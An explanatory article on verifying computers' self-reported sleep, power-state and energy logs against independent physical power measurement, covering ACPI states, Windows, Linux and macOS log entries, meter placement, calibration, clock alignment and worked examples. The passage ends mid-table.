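# Checking a computer system's own logs against independent physical measurement

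## What is a self-reported log, and what makes a check on it independent?

A self-reported log is a record of a computer system's activity written by the system itself or by software that its operator controls. The operator is the party that runs the hardware and makes claims about its use. For example, an operating system records when the machine started, slept and shut down, a server records how much electricity it drew, and a cluster of AI chips records the jobs it ran. Engineers rely on these logs for battery testing, fault-finding and energy accounting. An outsider who wanted to know what a company's AI chips had been computing would probably start with them too. Checking a log means comparing it with a physical quantity, usually electrical power, measured by an instrument outside the system.

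A laptop's event log might record that it went to sleep at 13:00 and woke at 16:00. If a meter between its power cord and the wall socket shows about one watt from shortly after 13:00 until 16:00, the reading is consistent with the log. If the meter shows 20 watts until 14:30, either the log is wrong or "sleep" in that log means something other than what the reader assumed. The meter reading can also mislead, because a sleeping laptop may draw 40 watts just to charge its battery. A fair test therefore needs a full battery or none. *Estimating the Energy Footprint of Software Systems* (Castor, 2024) shows a phone wired to a power meter with its battery removed.

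### What an entry can record

A log entry is a line that a program writes when its code reaches a certain point. The line is good evidence that the code ran, but weaker evidence that anything physical happened as a result. For example, an entry about sleep may record a request to sleep, an acknowledgement of that request, the system reaching the sleep state, or the time it spent there, and the wording often doesn't make clear which.

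On Linux, a program requests sleep by writing a word such as "mem" to a control file. This causes the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start the transition to sleep (Wysocki, 2017, *System Sleep States*). A log entry made at that moment records only the request.

An acknowledgement comes a little later. Most PCs follow a specification called ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface). *Waking and Sleeping*, the UEFI Forum's chapter on these transitions, specifies that the operating system runs a "prepare to sleep" routine in the firmware, the low-level software built into the computer. This notifies the firmware, but it can happen several seconds before the computer sleeps, and the routine does not switch any power. The operating system can still cancel the transition, in which case it should run the wake routine, according to a version of the specification hosted online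 by Linaro, a developer of software for Arm processors.

To put the machine to sleep, the operating system writes the type of sleep and a start bit to a hardware register, then loops until another bit signals that the machine has woken. The processor stops at some point in that loop. Under ACPI, a processor in a sleeping state executes no instructions, so no software running on it can log the moment sleep begins. Any entry about that moment is either a forecast written just before it or a reconstruction written afterwards. Sudden power loss leaves the same gap. Microsoft's *Kernel Power Event ID 41* explains that Windows writes event 41 at the next boot if it finds that the last shutdown was not clean, sometimes with too little information to establish what happened.

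Residency is the time a machine or component actually spends in a given power state. Limonciello's stated reason for *PM*, a change to Linux's power-management code, was that users could not easily find out how much of a sleep cycle the machine had spent in hardware sleep. They needed kernel tracing or vendor-specific files. A user could see that a laptop had been suspended for three hours without knowing whether the hardware had slept for nearly all of that time or none of it. The change added counters that report the time in hardware sleep in microseconds, for the last cycle and for all cycles since boot (Openwall mailing-list archive, 2023).

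A processor core's actual state can also differ from the requested one. Many cores run two streams of instructions, called hardware threads. According to *CPU Idle Time Management* in the Linux kernel documentation, when one thread requests an idle state, the hardware stops only that thread unless the core's other threads have also requested one. A log of idle requests would therefore overcount idle cores.

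### Power states

A power state is a defined operating condition of a machine or component. The names below follow ACPI and Microsoft's *System power states*:

- Working (S0): the machine runs programs, though it may power down parts that it is not using.
- Processor idle states (C-states): pauses, within the working state, in which the processor fetches and executes no instructions.
- Low-power idle (a form of S0, which Microsoft markets as Modern Standby): the screen is off and most of the hardware is quiet, but the machine can still react to the network or do maintenance.
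- Sleep (S1 to S3): the processor has stopped, and a trickle of power preserves the contents of memory.
- Hibernation (S4): the machine has copied its memory to disk and cut nearly all power. ACPI counts this as a fourth sleeping state.
- Off: either soft off (S5), after a full shutdown, with some circuits perhaps still live, or mechanical off (G3), with no power at all.

Everyday words like "sleep" don't match the states on this list well. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Modern Standby* (2026) reports that all newer Windows 11 PCs come with Modern Standby. Microsoft's *Modern Standby vs S3* states that such a machine stays in S0 throughout standby and does not use S1 to S3. So a new laptop that "slept" for three hours was, in ACPI's terms, working the whole time, ideally at very low power. On HP's support forum, the owner of a new laptop describes an event log that filled with network-adapter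 entries throughout a supposed sleep, but only when the laptop was plugged in. A processor in true ACPI sleep could not have written those entries.

For these machines, the useful figure is the percentage of a standby session spent in the deepest idle state, which Microsoft abbreviates to DRIPS. Microsoft's *Delivering a great energy efficiency experience with Modern Standby* rates 98 percent or more as excellent and sets 80 percent as the minimum for hardware certification. At that minimum, our three-hour sleep could include 36 minutes outside DRIPS.

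Hibernation and soft off cause the opposite trouble, because the log contains a distinction that a power measurement would struggle to test. The two states are nearly identical in hardware terms, and according to an Intel datasheet, hibernation looks the same as soft off from outside. When a user picks "shut down", Windows by default performs a fast startup shutdown, in which it logs the user off, saves the kernel to disk and enters S4 (hibernation). The user sees what looks like a full shutdown. A meter on the cord would show almost no power draw in either hibernation or soft off.

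### What the instruments measure

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, P = ΔE/Δt, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, measured in joules or watt-hours. The difference matters when checking a log. Suppose a laptop draws 1 watt asleep and 20 watts awake. Three hours of unbroken sleep use 3 watt-hours. If the laptop wakes for ten minutes in that time, the total is about 6.2 watt-hours, but a steady draw of 2.1 watts with no waking would give about the same total. The energy total shows that the laptop used more than expected, but only a trace of power over time shows that it woke for ten minutes.

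The most common instrument is a plug meter, which sits between the cord and the socket and measures all the power the machine draws. A shunt resistor is a small known resistance placed in the supply line, and the voltage across it divided by the resistance gives the current. A current clamp closes around a wire and senses the magnetic field of the current inside, so the wire doesn't have to be cut. The clamp must enclose only one conductor, because the fields of the outgoing and returning currents cancel. A Rogowski coil also wraps around the conductor, but its output depends on how fast the current changes. The instrument must add up this output over time to recover the current, and it can't measure a steady direct current. An antenna or small field probe needs no contact with the wiring. It picks up electromagnetic emissions from computation, which are useful for studying timing and patterns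 but much less useful for measuring power.

How often an instrument takes a reading limits what it can detect. Castor gives 1,000 readings a second for the energy counters in Intel processors, 5,000 for an industrial power meter and up to 100,000 for a good converter attached to a current clamp. A meter that samples once a second can miss a program that finishes in less than a second, but it would be adequate for the three-hour sleep.

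Where the meter is attached matters as much. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (Jagannadharao, Beckage and colleagues, 2024) lists the levels at which power can be measured, from the whole data centre through system, rack and server down to the single component. A meter at the higher levels misses little electricity, but it combines the machine's use with that of its neighbours.

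### Three tests of independence

Jagannadharao and colleagues count both physical meters and hardware-reported telemetry as direct measurement. Telemetry means readings, such as power or temperature, that a system takes of itself and reports through its own software. Grouping the two makes sense for someone who wants to cut an electricity bill, but not for someone checking a log, because telemetry is itself a self-reported log.

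An independent measurement, in the sense needed here, passes three tests. The sensor is physically separate from the system under check. The data reach the reader without passing through that system. And someone other than the operator controls the instrument, including its calibration and its stored readings. This is how four common arrangements come out:

| Reading | Separate sensor? | Data avoid the checked system? | Control outside the operator's hands? |
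|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip power sensor | No | No | No |
| Server's power-supply reading | Partly | Partly | No |
| Plug meter logged by the same computer | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Meter that the verifier owns and reads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The on-chip sensor meets none of the criteria for an independent check. It may be quite accurate, but the reader has to take the manufacturer's word for how it works. Castor used Apple's built-in power tool to measure a small benchmark on a laptop, and notes that Apple does not disclose how the tool collects its data. Castor trusted it more for tuning programs than for comparing machines.

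A server's power supply is separate from the processor and can measure the power coming in from the wall. The reading usually travels through a management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board, so a crash or a bug in the main operating system would not affect it. But the controller is still part of the server, and whoever administers the server also administers the controller.

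A plug meter that reports to the computer it measures is a weaker check than it appears, because a fault in that computer's clock or storage can corrupt both the log and the meter record. A more basic problem is that a sleeping processor executes no instructions, so it cannot collect readings. Unless the meter has its own memory, its record will be missing the three hours in dispute.

The remaining option is the meter belonging to the verifier, the outside party that checks the operator's claims. This meter passes all three tests as long as the machine has no second power feed that bypasses it.

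Not every check needs all three. In *Software Validation using Power Profiles*, Lencevicius, Metz and Ran, all at Nokia, wanted to know whether phone software was using hardware it should not have been using. They put a multimeter on a phone's battery line and had a separate PC log about 33 readings a second, while the phone's software trace came out through another interface. They then aligned the readings and the trace in time and compared the measured power with what the trace implied. For the application they show, the two differed by less than 5 percent, apart from some spikes due to components they had not modelled. Nokia controlled both the phone and the meter, so the set-up fails the test of control. That hardly matters for finding a bug, but it would matter a great deal if Nokia had been trying to convince a sceptical outsider.

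### Four kinds of log error

A log entry is overstated when it records more than physically occurred, whether an event, a duration or an amount. A minor example would be a system that logs "entering sleep" but then aborts the transition.

A log can mislead by omitting entries that should exist. On a forum for the inventory program Lansweeper, Gst4r (2020) complained that a PC logged going into standby but never logged waking, so almost the whole uptime calendar showed standby. Each entry may have been true, but the missing ones made the calendar greatly overstate the time spent in standby. Outside measurement is well suited to finding omissions, and Lencevicius and colleagues list finding holes in the software trace among the reasons to measure power. In their hypothetical example, pausing a video should leave the network card idle. If the card stayed busy, a power trace could reveal it,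 but a test of the program's output would not.

A misdated entry records a real event at the wrong time. *The system has returned from a low power state* (Anonymous, 2023) includes a Windows log in which the entries for entering sleep and for resuming both carry the time 09:42. The next entry shows Windows moving its clock forward by 1,674,673 milliseconds, just under 28 minutes, to match the hardware clock, which had kept running. The system had evidently recorded the resume before it corrected the time. Subtracting one timestamp from the other would give a sleep of less than a minute, but a further entry, written after the correction, gives the right interval. The user also remembered a trip to the grocery store at about that time, which is informal evidence from outside the machine, though aligning a log's clock with a meter's takes more care.

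The last kind is an entry that records the right event but the wrong duration. According to a draft of the Linux sleep counters on a patch site run by Linaro, the limited size of the hardware counters might make the figure inaccurate for longer sleeps. A duration that is too long is also an overstatement, but an audit that looked only for overstatements would miss one that is too short.

### Why a second log adds little

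A second log entry is not an independent check on a doubtful one if the same component produced both. On Windows, the same event will often appear in more than one log. Chappell, an analyst who documents Windows internals, lists four logs that receive events from a single component, Kernel-Power, each taking a different selection. Two entries from Kernel-Power can match perfectly and both be wrong, because both depend on what the same code has recorded as the machine's state.

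Let A be the first entry and B the second. Once A is known, B multiplies the odds that the computer slept by the ratio P(B | A, slept) / P(B | A, did not sleep). If one program writes both lines whenever it writes either, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and B leaves the odds unchanged. The duplicate does help if someone deletes or damages one of the files. The program does not write a plug meter's readings, so the ratio for the meter can be very large.

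The comparison that Microsoft requires for certification falls between those two. It checks the DRIPS percentage calculated by software against the percentage from the hardware and allows a difference of up to 10 percent. This can catch software that counted a request for deep idle as deep idle achieved. But both figures come from inside the machine, so a verifier who doubts the operator would have reason to doubt both.

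## How is a logged event compared with an outside measurement?

To check a log entry, the verifier works out what a meter should read if the entry is true, records what the meter actually reads, and matches the two in time. A mistake at any stage can make a true entry look false or a false one look true.

### From a log entry to a predicted reading

A meter measures power, so to check the log entry "the computer slept from 23:00 to 07:00", the verifier first needs to know how much power the machine draws in each state that the log records. The verifier can then turn the entry into a prediction that the power trace will drop to the sleeping level at about 23:00, stay flat, and rise at about 07:00.

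The test is easier when the power levels are further apart. Microsoft's *Measuring and reducing your PC's electricity cost* (2011) reports that one Windows 7 PC used 102 watts when idle and 4 watts in S3 sleep, a difference large enough to show on even a poor plug meter.

Claims about several components need a more elaborate prediction. Lencevicius and colleagues, who ran the Nokia phone test, model each component as a set of states, assign each state a power level or a formula for one, and combine the components. Running the logged events through this model in time order gives a predicted power for every moment, and any disagreement with the measured power counts as a violation. A test can also set the shortest and longest time allowed between two events, so a component that stays on too long fails even if its power level is right. A violation alone doesn't show the cause, which may be an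 error in the log or a component missing from the model.

A prediction can also be about the effect of changing a setting. In *Extensible and Versatile Energy Measurement Framework for CPUs*, Oberhauser (2024) found that the residency counters on an Intel chip showed only a shallow idle state for the chip as a whole. If the counters were right, disabling the deeper whole-chip states should have changed very little, but it drastically changed the chip's behaviour in its deepest core idle state. Oberhauser therefore suspects that the counters misreport. The power figures in that test came from the chip's own sensor, so it was a consistency check rather than an independent one.

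### Where to attach the meter

Electricity can be measured at several points on its way to a chip. It enters at the wall plug, the power supply converts it to 12 volts or less, and regulators on the main board lower the voltage again to what the chip needs. For *Power Measurements for Compute Nodes*, Ilsche, Hackenberg and colleagues fitted instruments at several of these points in two machines at Technische Universität Dresden.

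Ilsche and colleagues could resolve shorter events when they measured closer to the chip. At the regulators, they could distinguish stretches of code about 10 microseconds long. On the 12-volt lines, the limit was about 70 microseconds with shunt resistors on one machine and about 120 with magnetic-field sensors on the other. Sampling the 12-volt lines faster would not reveal shorter events, because the circuits in between smooth them out. But the regulator readings did not fit the 12-volt readings under any plausible model, and Ilsche and colleagues advise against using them as absolute figures.

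For a claim about a whole laptop over several hours, the wall plug is the natural place to measure. A meter there captures all the power the laptop draws, and smoothing over microseconds doesn't matter over that span. Wall measurements can still go wrong for mundane reasons. In *The Power Management User Interface Study*, Pixley, Kunrath and colleagues (2021) metered office desktops at the University of California, Irvine, and found six cases in which someone had left the computer itself off the metered power strip. Some offices also had outlets that cut the power when the room was empty. A meter on such an outlet would show a drop to zero that was not caused by the computer shutting itself down.

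### How often to take a reading

The sampling rate depends on the shortest event the verifier wants to test. If a meter takes a momentary reading every Δ seconds, an event that lasts at least Δ will include at least one reading. An event that lasts 2Δ will include at least two, which is safer because a single odd reading may be noise. The start and end of the event are each uncertain by up to Δ.

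A meter doesn't always sample at its advertised rate. Oberhauser used a meter advertised at 10 samples a second and got between 3 and 5, so he lengthened each measurement from 100 milliseconds to a second. Cheap meters also generally measure short events poorly. *Data-driven Software-based Power Estimation for Embedded Devices* (2024) compares measuring a single run of a program that lasts about a second with running it in a three-minute loop and dividing the total by the number of runs. The single-run measurements varied far more. Looping works in a laboratory, but a verifier can't repeat a logged event.

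The comparison also depends on which readings the meter's system stores. NASA's *README for Plug Load Data* describes power strips that sent a reading about once a second, but the system archived only each minute's minimum, mean and maximum. Suppose a laptop that sleeps at 0.6 watts wakes to 12 watts for ten seconds. That minute's mean of 2.5 watts could have several explanations, but the maximum of 12 watts shows that the laptop woke.

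### Idle transitions shorter than a millisecond

Processor cores enter and leave idle states far too quickly for any of these meters to capture. *System Monitoring with lo2s* (Ilsche, Schöne and colleagues, 2018) compares these transitions with an external power trace. The lo2s tool records Linux kernel events, including each core's entry into and exit from idle. A separate computer recorded the processor's direct-current power with a resolution of 2 microseconds, and the researchers merged the two records after the run, so collecting the power data did not disturb the machine.

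The test program woke one core once a second, kept it busy for 200 microseconds and let it go idle again. According to the kernel's events, the core was active for about 220 microseconds, including some overhead. Power rose from 44 to 48 watts for that time. After the kernel logged the core as idle, power stayed at 45 to 46 watts for another 230 to 240 microseconds before returning to its starting level. Power was therefore raised for about 460 microseconds in total, roughly twice as long as the log showed the core active.

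The cause is undocumented. Ilsche and colleagues think the hardware probably waits for a grace period before it cuts power to the core. When they woke the core within that period, it responded in about 1 microsecond instead of the usual 17, as expected if the core still had power. After all cores had been active, the extra power was also similar to that of a shallow idle state.

The idle entry accurately recorded what the kernel had requested, but it came more than 200 microseconds before the core's power dropped. If a core woke this way a thousand times a second, with the same delay each time, the log would show it idle 78 percent of the time, but its power would be down only 54 percent of the time.

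A good wall meter would have missed the transition entirely. The Dresden group's reference meter (a calibrated external instrument with a stated uncertainty small enough for checking other readings) is a power analyser with an uncertainty of 0.07 percent plus 0.25 watts. It samples quickly internally but reports only 20 averages a second, each covering 50 milliseconds. The transition used about 1.2 millijoules more than staying idle would have, which raises a 50-millisecond average by about 0.025 watts, a tenth of the fixed part of the analyser's uncertainty. Even if so small a rise could be detected, it would not show when the core had woken within those 50 milliseconds.

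### Calibration

Calibration compares the instrument with a more accurate one. Ilsche and colleagues calibrated their shunt resistors and found that some were up to 10 percent off their specified values, probably because of extra resistance at the contacts. An error of that size would make every current reading wrong by about the same percentage.

They then tested the finished set-up by connecting it and the reference meter to the same 12-volt lines and running a range of workloads for ten seconds each. They compared only the middle nine seconds of each run, so that a small difference in recorded start times would not look like an error in power. The two power measurements agreed to within 1.7 percent.

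Calibration also becomes less reliable over time. Ilsche and colleagues suggest repeating it every twelve months or so. In three years of use, two of their amplifiers failed and screws came loose. A standard test for computers as products covers off, sleep and idle modes. According to iTeh Standards' *Desktop and notebook computers*, the test requires a true RMS meter, which reads correctly even when the current is not a smooth wave, and sets requirements for the meter's accuracy and sampling.

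### Putting the log and the trace on one clock

The computer's clock stamps the log entries and the meter's clock stamps the readings. One clock may be ahead of the other, and one may run slightly faster, which engineers call drift. If both run steadily, a straight line converts one time into the other:

t_meter = a + b × t_log

Here a is the offset and b is the ratio of the two speeds. To find them, the verifier needs moments that appear in both records. With one such moment it is possible to find a, on the assumption that b is exactly 1. Two moments, logged at L1 and L2 and visible in the trace at M1 and M2, give both:

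b = (M2 − M1) / (L2 − L1) and a = M1 − b × L1

A low-cost clock drifts by ten parts per million, according to Ilsche and colleagues, which is 0.6 milliseconds in a minute and about 0.3 seconds in eight hours. Aligning the two clocks at one shared moment is therefore enough to check a night's sleep to the nearest few seconds, but not to time the idle transitions described above. Setting both clocks over a network isn't precise enough for those transitions either.

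A common way to create a moment that appears in both records is to have the tested device produce a recognisable pattern in its own power draw. A program keeps every core busy, then lets them all rest, and logs its start time. The same pattern appears in the meter's trace. Oberhauser did this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with one second busy and one second asleep, repeated once. He put the pattern only at the start because his runs lasted about a minute and he considered drift unlikely to matter. Ilsche and colleagues ran theirs at the start and the end and interpolated between them, which usually aligned the records to within 50 microseconds. This method can't place the edge of a pattern more precisely than the interval between two meter readings.

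Ordinary work also makes power go up and down, so a simple pattern could be mistaken for it. Chang and Chang (2021), in *Accurate Power Measurement Using Power Line Communication*, propose a coded message instead:

1. Just before the event, a small program on the device alternates between instructions that use slightly more power and instructions that use slightly less. A hardware timer sets the length of each bit.
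2. The message opens with a fixed sequence that is very unlikely to occur by chance, so the software reading the trace can find the beginning.
3. A rise in power stands for 1 and a fall for 0, a scheme called Manchester coding. If a high level stood for 1, a high bit sent while the device's power happened to be falling could look like a low one.
4. The message identifies the event and whether it is starting or stopping. Extra bits let the receiver detect and correct errors.
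5. A second message follows immediately after the event, and the power used between the two messages belongs to the event.

A cable could instead tell the meter when to start, but it would draw power. For an earphone that runs on about 10 milliamps, Chang and Chang estimate that a USB or serial link adds 3 to 5 milliamps, an error of 30 to 50 percent. They describe a design but report no trial of it. The design would also be slow with an ordinary meter. At 20 readings a second, with two readings for each half of a bit, a 32-bit message would take 6.4 seconds.

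For a sleep entry, the messages have to be sent before the machine sleeps and after it wakes, because a sleeping processor can't run the program that sends them. If the log's clock stops during sleep, two markers on either side of an eight-hour sleep might appear a few seconds apart, and the formula above would give a badly wrong value for b. *Energy Drain of the Object Detection Processing Pipeline for Mobile Devices* (2020) takes its log times from an Android clock that stops in deep sleep, and aligns them with an external power monitor using the touch that launches the test app. The Windows log in the previous section would cause a similar error, because its clock jumped forward by 28 minutes after a resume. The verifier needs either a clock that runs through sleep or a separate alignment on each side of it.

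Other set-ups get by without a pattern in the power draw:

- In the appendix to *Human-Centered Editable Speech-to-Sign-Language Generation via Streaming Conformer-Transformer and Resampling Hook* (2025), software sends an electrical pulse at the start of each video frame. A second instrument records the pulses 24 million times a second alongside a power trace of 5,000 readings a second.
- *PlatformX* (2025) has a trigger start the meter's capture before each run of an AI model on a phone and another stop it afterwards, because the clocks may drift in a long session and some models take longer than others.
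- *Unveiling the Energy Vampires* (2024) reports a case in which no straight-line correction fitted. The remedy was to use lines in the program's log, such as the start of each test, as checkpoints and to align the records one stretch at a time.
- *FaasMeter* (2024) shifts one power signal along another until they fit best, and repeats this periodically to catch drift.

Shifting one record in time until it best matches the other suits two power readings of the same server. It would be a poor way to audit a log against a meter, because it would hide a constant timing error in the log. A power marker avoids this problem as long as its logged time is correct. That time still comes from the system under test, so an operator who can edit the log can edit the marker's time too.

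### Matching steps to entries

Steps between two well-separated power levels are simple to find. The verifier sets a threshold halfway between the levels and counts a crossing only if the power stays on the new side for several readings. Oberhauser's trace shows clear steps of this kind. As the four cores of the Raspberry Pi went to sleep one after another, the whole board's power fell from 6.17 to 4.42 watts, about 0.44 watts for each core. A spike interrupted the last stretch. The software's own data showed that it had repeated a measurement there because a core had woken too often, so the log and the meter had both recorded the same unplanned event.

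A step will never fall at exactly the logged time, so the verifier needs a matching tolerance, the largest gap at which a step and an entry still count as the same event. It should cover the clock error, the interval between readings, the precision of the log's timestamps and the machine's settling time. *Hawk* (2024), a paper on recognising household appliances by their power draw, explains why the clock error has to be included. If two clocks can differ by up to E, an event within E of a boundary may end up on the wrong side of it.

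The verifier should fix the tolerance before comparing anything, because a wide tolerance makes chance matches likely. Suppose the trace contains 40 unrelated steps in eight hours. For a log entry at a random time, the chance that at least one step falls within τ seconds of it is about 1 − exp(−2τ × 40 / 28,800). That chance is 1.4 percent with a tolerance of 5 seconds but 57 percent with a tolerance of 5 minutes, so a match at the wider tolerance would be very weak evidence.

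Each entry then gets one of three verdicts. It is confirmed if the predicted step occurs within the tolerance and the power afterwards stays at the predicted level. It is contradicted if the trace is good enough to rule it out. Otherwise it is undecidable, perhaps because readings are missing or the event was too short for the meter. The verifier should report the three counts separately, since a log could otherwise score well because most of its entries were untestable. The verifier should also list separately any steps that have no entry, as possible omissions.

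### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A laptop with a full battery draws 12 watts awake and 0.6 watts asleep. Its log records sleep from 23:00 to 07:00. A plug meter measures an average of 3.4 watts over those eight hours.

Eight hours of sleep should have used 4.8 watt-hours, but the laptop used 27.2. If it was only ever awake or asleep, the share of time asleep is

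f = (12 − 3.4) / (12 − 0.6) = 0.75

which comes to about six hours of sleep and two hours awake. The log would then have overstated the sleep by two hours.

That calculation assumes only two states. A laptop that sat in a shallow idle state at a steady 3.4 watts all night would have the same average without having slept at all. Mixtures of the three states also fit, so the average rules out eight hours at 0.6 watts but is compatible with any amount of sleep from zero to six hours. As with the three-hour sleep in the previous section, a trace over time is needed to tell the cases apart. It would distinguish, for example, six hours near 0.6 watts and two near 12 from a flat line at 3.4.

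Now add the meter's uncertainty. Suppose the 12-watt and 0.6-watt levels come from a different, accurate instrument, and only the 3.4-watt average is in doubt. An error of one watt in the average shifts f by 1/11.4, or about 9 percentage points:

| Uncertainty of the average | Possible sleep, if only two states | Verdict on "eight hours" |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 W | 5.9 to 6.2 hours | Contradicted |
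| ±1 W | 5.3 to 6.7 hours | Contradicted |
| ±3 W | 3.9 to 8 hours | Undecidable |

An uncertainty of 3 watts is only 1 percent of full scale on a meter with a 300-watt range. A simple remedy is to measure all three values with the same meter. A constant offset then cancels out of the formula, and so does an error that scales every reading by the same factor.

The matching tolerance affects whether the log's sleep and wake entries are confirmed. Suppose a laptop logs that it went to sleep at 23:00 and woke at 07:00, but the power trace falls to 0.6 watts at 23:00:40 and rises to 12 watts at 05:03, where it stays. If the clocks may be 30 seconds apart, the meter reads once a second and the laptop takes up to 15 seconds to settle, these add up to a tolerance of 46 seconds, and the verifier confirms the sleep entry. If power markers reduce the clock error to 1 second, the tolerance shrinks to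 17 seconds and the same entry is contradicted, because the laptop stayed awake for a while after logging that it slept. The wake entry is nearly two hours late, so it fails under either tolerance. A tolerance wide enough to accept it would accept almost any entry.

### A field study of 407 desktops

Pixley and colleagues collected both kinds of record at a larger scale. Software on 407 office desktops logged whether each was active, idle, asleep or off, while plug meters sent their readings separately to the researchers' server. On average, a desktop's state was unknown from the software logs 29.9 percent of the time. The researchers compared power readings from those gaps with readings from when the state was known, which reduced the unknown share to 4.4 percent.

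They wanted to fill gaps, but an audit would have to work differently because their method relies on the log for the power level of each state. If the software had consistently recorded idle time as sleep, the filled gaps would have repeated the mistake. An auditor should instead put each machine to sleep, watch it, and measure its power level in that state.

Some of the errors ran in the opposite direction from the laptop's. When an idle entry and a sleep entry had the same timestamp, the software treated the sleep as idle time. On eight computers with very short sleep delays, the software shut down before it could register the sleep. Twenty-eight participants complained that their usage reports did not always show sleep they expected. In 17 of those cases the computer had stayed awake, and in the rest other faults had caused errors in the report.

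An unexpected software update from the manufacturer reset all 117 meters then in use, and someone had to collect and reconfigure each one. The researchers excluded the energy data for 44 computers, and another 67 lacked most or all of theirs. An auditor could have decided very little about these computers, which made up 27 percent of the sample.

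## When do logs claim more than the machine did?

Even when the software has no bug, someone can overstate a log entry by reading a line from one stage of a process as proof that a later stage also happened. A computer goes to sleep in many stages, so there are many chances to make this mistake.

### One sleep in the Windows event log

Users and administrators normally read the Windows System log, which receives only a few of the system's power events. According to Chappell, far more go to a diagnostic log that stays off unless someone turns it on. He worked from the event definitions and kernel code of Windows versions up to a 2020 release of Windows 10, and he warns that the definitions are sometimes wrong. The main events in one sleep are:

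| Step | Event | Log | What the entry proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows announces the sleep | 42 | System | Windows intended to sleep |
| Windows suspends programs and services | 16 to 19 | Diagnostic | Windows dealt with that program or service |
| Windows powers down devices | 35 and 36 | Diagnostic | Windows started and finished this phase |
| The hardware sleeps | None | None | No software is running to write an entry |
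| Windows wakes the devices | 37 and 38 | Diagnostic | The processor is running again |
| Windows announces the resume | 107 | System | Windows is running again |

Event 42 reads "The system is entering sleep." Its original internal name describes it as a pre-sleep notification, so Windows writes it while the machine is still awake. The event also stores a target state and an effective state. Windows records both values before the sleep, so neither can confirm what the hardware did next, even though "effective" sounds like an observation.

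Two other events in the System log can show that the sleep failed. Event 40 identifies a driver that stopped the transition. Windows writes event 41 at the next boot after an unclean stop. One of its fields records whether a sleep was in progress, and another records how far it had got, though Microsoft has not documented the second field's values. If a laptop logs event 42, crashes on its way to sleep, and stays unresponsive until morning, a program that counts all the time between event 42 and the next sign of activity as sleep would wrongly report a full night of sleep.

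Wake times were harder to check on older machines. Before version 1511 of Windows 10, Windows sent event 107, the kernel's entry for waking, only to the diagnostic log, so the System log normally had only the kernel's entry for going to sleep. An auditor would have to take the wake time from another component.

Even an accurate entry may describe a step that had no effect. Older versions of Windows asked each program for permission before suspending, and a program could refuse. Chappell found that the Windows Vista kernel still sent and logged these requests, but the component that collected the answers ignored refusals, so programs could no longer prevent the suspension. The readable text of an event can also be wrong even when the stored data is right. One event about timer settings prints a number where it should print the name of the program responsible. An auditor should therefore export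 the raw fields as well as the text.

Microsoft's *PwrTest Sleep Scenario* describes a tool that makes these entries easier to test. The tool puts a machine through repeated sleep cycles and records the target state, the effective state and the time taken to suspend and resume. By default, it waits 90 seconds and then requests 60 seconds of sleep, so ten cycles would take about 25 minutes. An auditor who ran them with the machine on a plug meter would learn how far its log entries precede the changes in its power draw.

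### Linux and macOS

Linux keeps counters for sleep, whereas Windows mostly logs a sequence of events. Debian's *sysfs-power*, a copy of the kernel's documentation, lists one counter for successful entries into sleep and another for failures. Further counters break down the failures by stage, such as freezing programs, preparing devices, and suspending or resuming them. The kernel also records the last device and the last step that failed. These records are more useful to an auditor than a single "entering sleep" line because they count failed attempts separately, but they don't give a history. If the failure counter rises by three overnight, the kernel's file on the last failed step describes only one of those failures. The kernel can log more detailed messages, but doesn't by default.

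The success counter records that the kernel completed its part of the transition. The hardware-sleep counters introduced in the first section show whether the hardware followed. The file max_hw_sleep gives the longest sleep those counters can report reliably. For example, a 32-bit register counting microseconds would overflow after about 72 minutes. An auditor should check max_hw_sleep before relying on the sleep time reported for an eight-hour night.

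The macOS log is more talkative. The Eclectic Light Company's *Exploring Sierra 10.12.5 sleep and wake in the log 1* follows an iMac to sleep and back:

1. The service that handles push notifications logs that it is preparing for sleep.
2. Other services finish their housekeeping and acknowledge that they are ready. In the example, the kernel waited about five seconds for one response.
3. The kernel shuts down the wireless and wired network links, logs "System Sleep", and works through components such as the Thunderbolt controller.
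4. The kernel writes a final line containing a clock value, and the log goes silent.
5. On waking, the kernel logs "System Wake". Services then prepare for a "dark wake", in which the Mac runs without turning on its display, and the kernel may promote this to a full wake.

The last line before the gap in the log can come more than seven seconds after the first line about preparing for sleep, so someone who dated the sleep from that first line would overstate its length by the difference. This hardly matters over a night, but it would be a large error in a test with ten-second sleeps. Some entries are also confusing, such as those just before the gap that refer to starting processor cores when the Mac is most probably shutting them down.

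The log's only evidence that the Mac slept is a gap in its entries. A Mac that froze after the last entry would leave the same gap. A power trace would distinguish the two cases if the frozen Mac kept drawing as much power as it did while working.

### Low-power idle and two kinds of residency

Microsoft's SleepStudy tool reports how laptops with low-power idle spend their standby time. Microsoft's *Sleep Study* (2014) defines a session as the time from screen off to screen on. During that time, Windows may install updates, and the user may play music or be on a Skype call. A three-hour session therefore means only that the screen was off for three hours.

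The tool divides the session into time in DRIPS, the deepest idle state, and time outside it. To reach DRIPS, Windows first quietens apps and system software, then prepares devices and their drivers, according to Microsoft's *Key concepts overview*. Microsoft's *Transitioning between idle and active states* lists the conditions for the main chip to return to DRIPS: devices outside the chip and the controllers on it have powered down, network and radio devices are in their low-power states, background tasks have finished, and the processors are idle.

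Windows can check those conditions only from the hardware information available to it, so some chips report two figures. Microsoft's *Modern standby SleepStudy common problem examples* defines software DRIPS as the Windows power manager's view of when the chip can enter its low-power state, based on the state of the devices and the processors' idle time. It defines hardware DRIPS as the time the chip physically spends in its lowest power state. A small controller or microcode on the chip handles the final step and may delay or prevent entry for reasons that Windows can't detect. The software figure can therefore overstate how long the chip spent in that state, so Microsoft's *Modern Standby resume performance* tells testers to check that the system entered hardware DRIPS.

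Linux divides sleep between software and hardware in the same way. In a guide to sleep states, Wysocki calls suspend-to-idle a "pure software" form of suspend, in which the kernel freezes programs and puts devices into low-power states so that the processors can reach their deepest idle states. According to Debian's *amd-debugging.rst*, the hardware on AMD machines then enters its own sleep state, whose duration the hardware-sleep counters measure.

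The hardware figure is better evidence, but it has limits that an outside meter doesn't share. It covers the main chip and not the whole laptop. A USB device that tells Windows it has powered down but goes on drawing a watt would leave both percentages high. DRIPS also has no fixed value in watts. Microsoft's *debugging problems with standby* describes it as the lowest power the system can reach given its "power floor", so a badly designed laptop could spend 99 percent of the night in DRIPS and still drain its battery. The three readings together narrow down the fault:

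| Software DRIPS | Hardware DRIPS | Metered power | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
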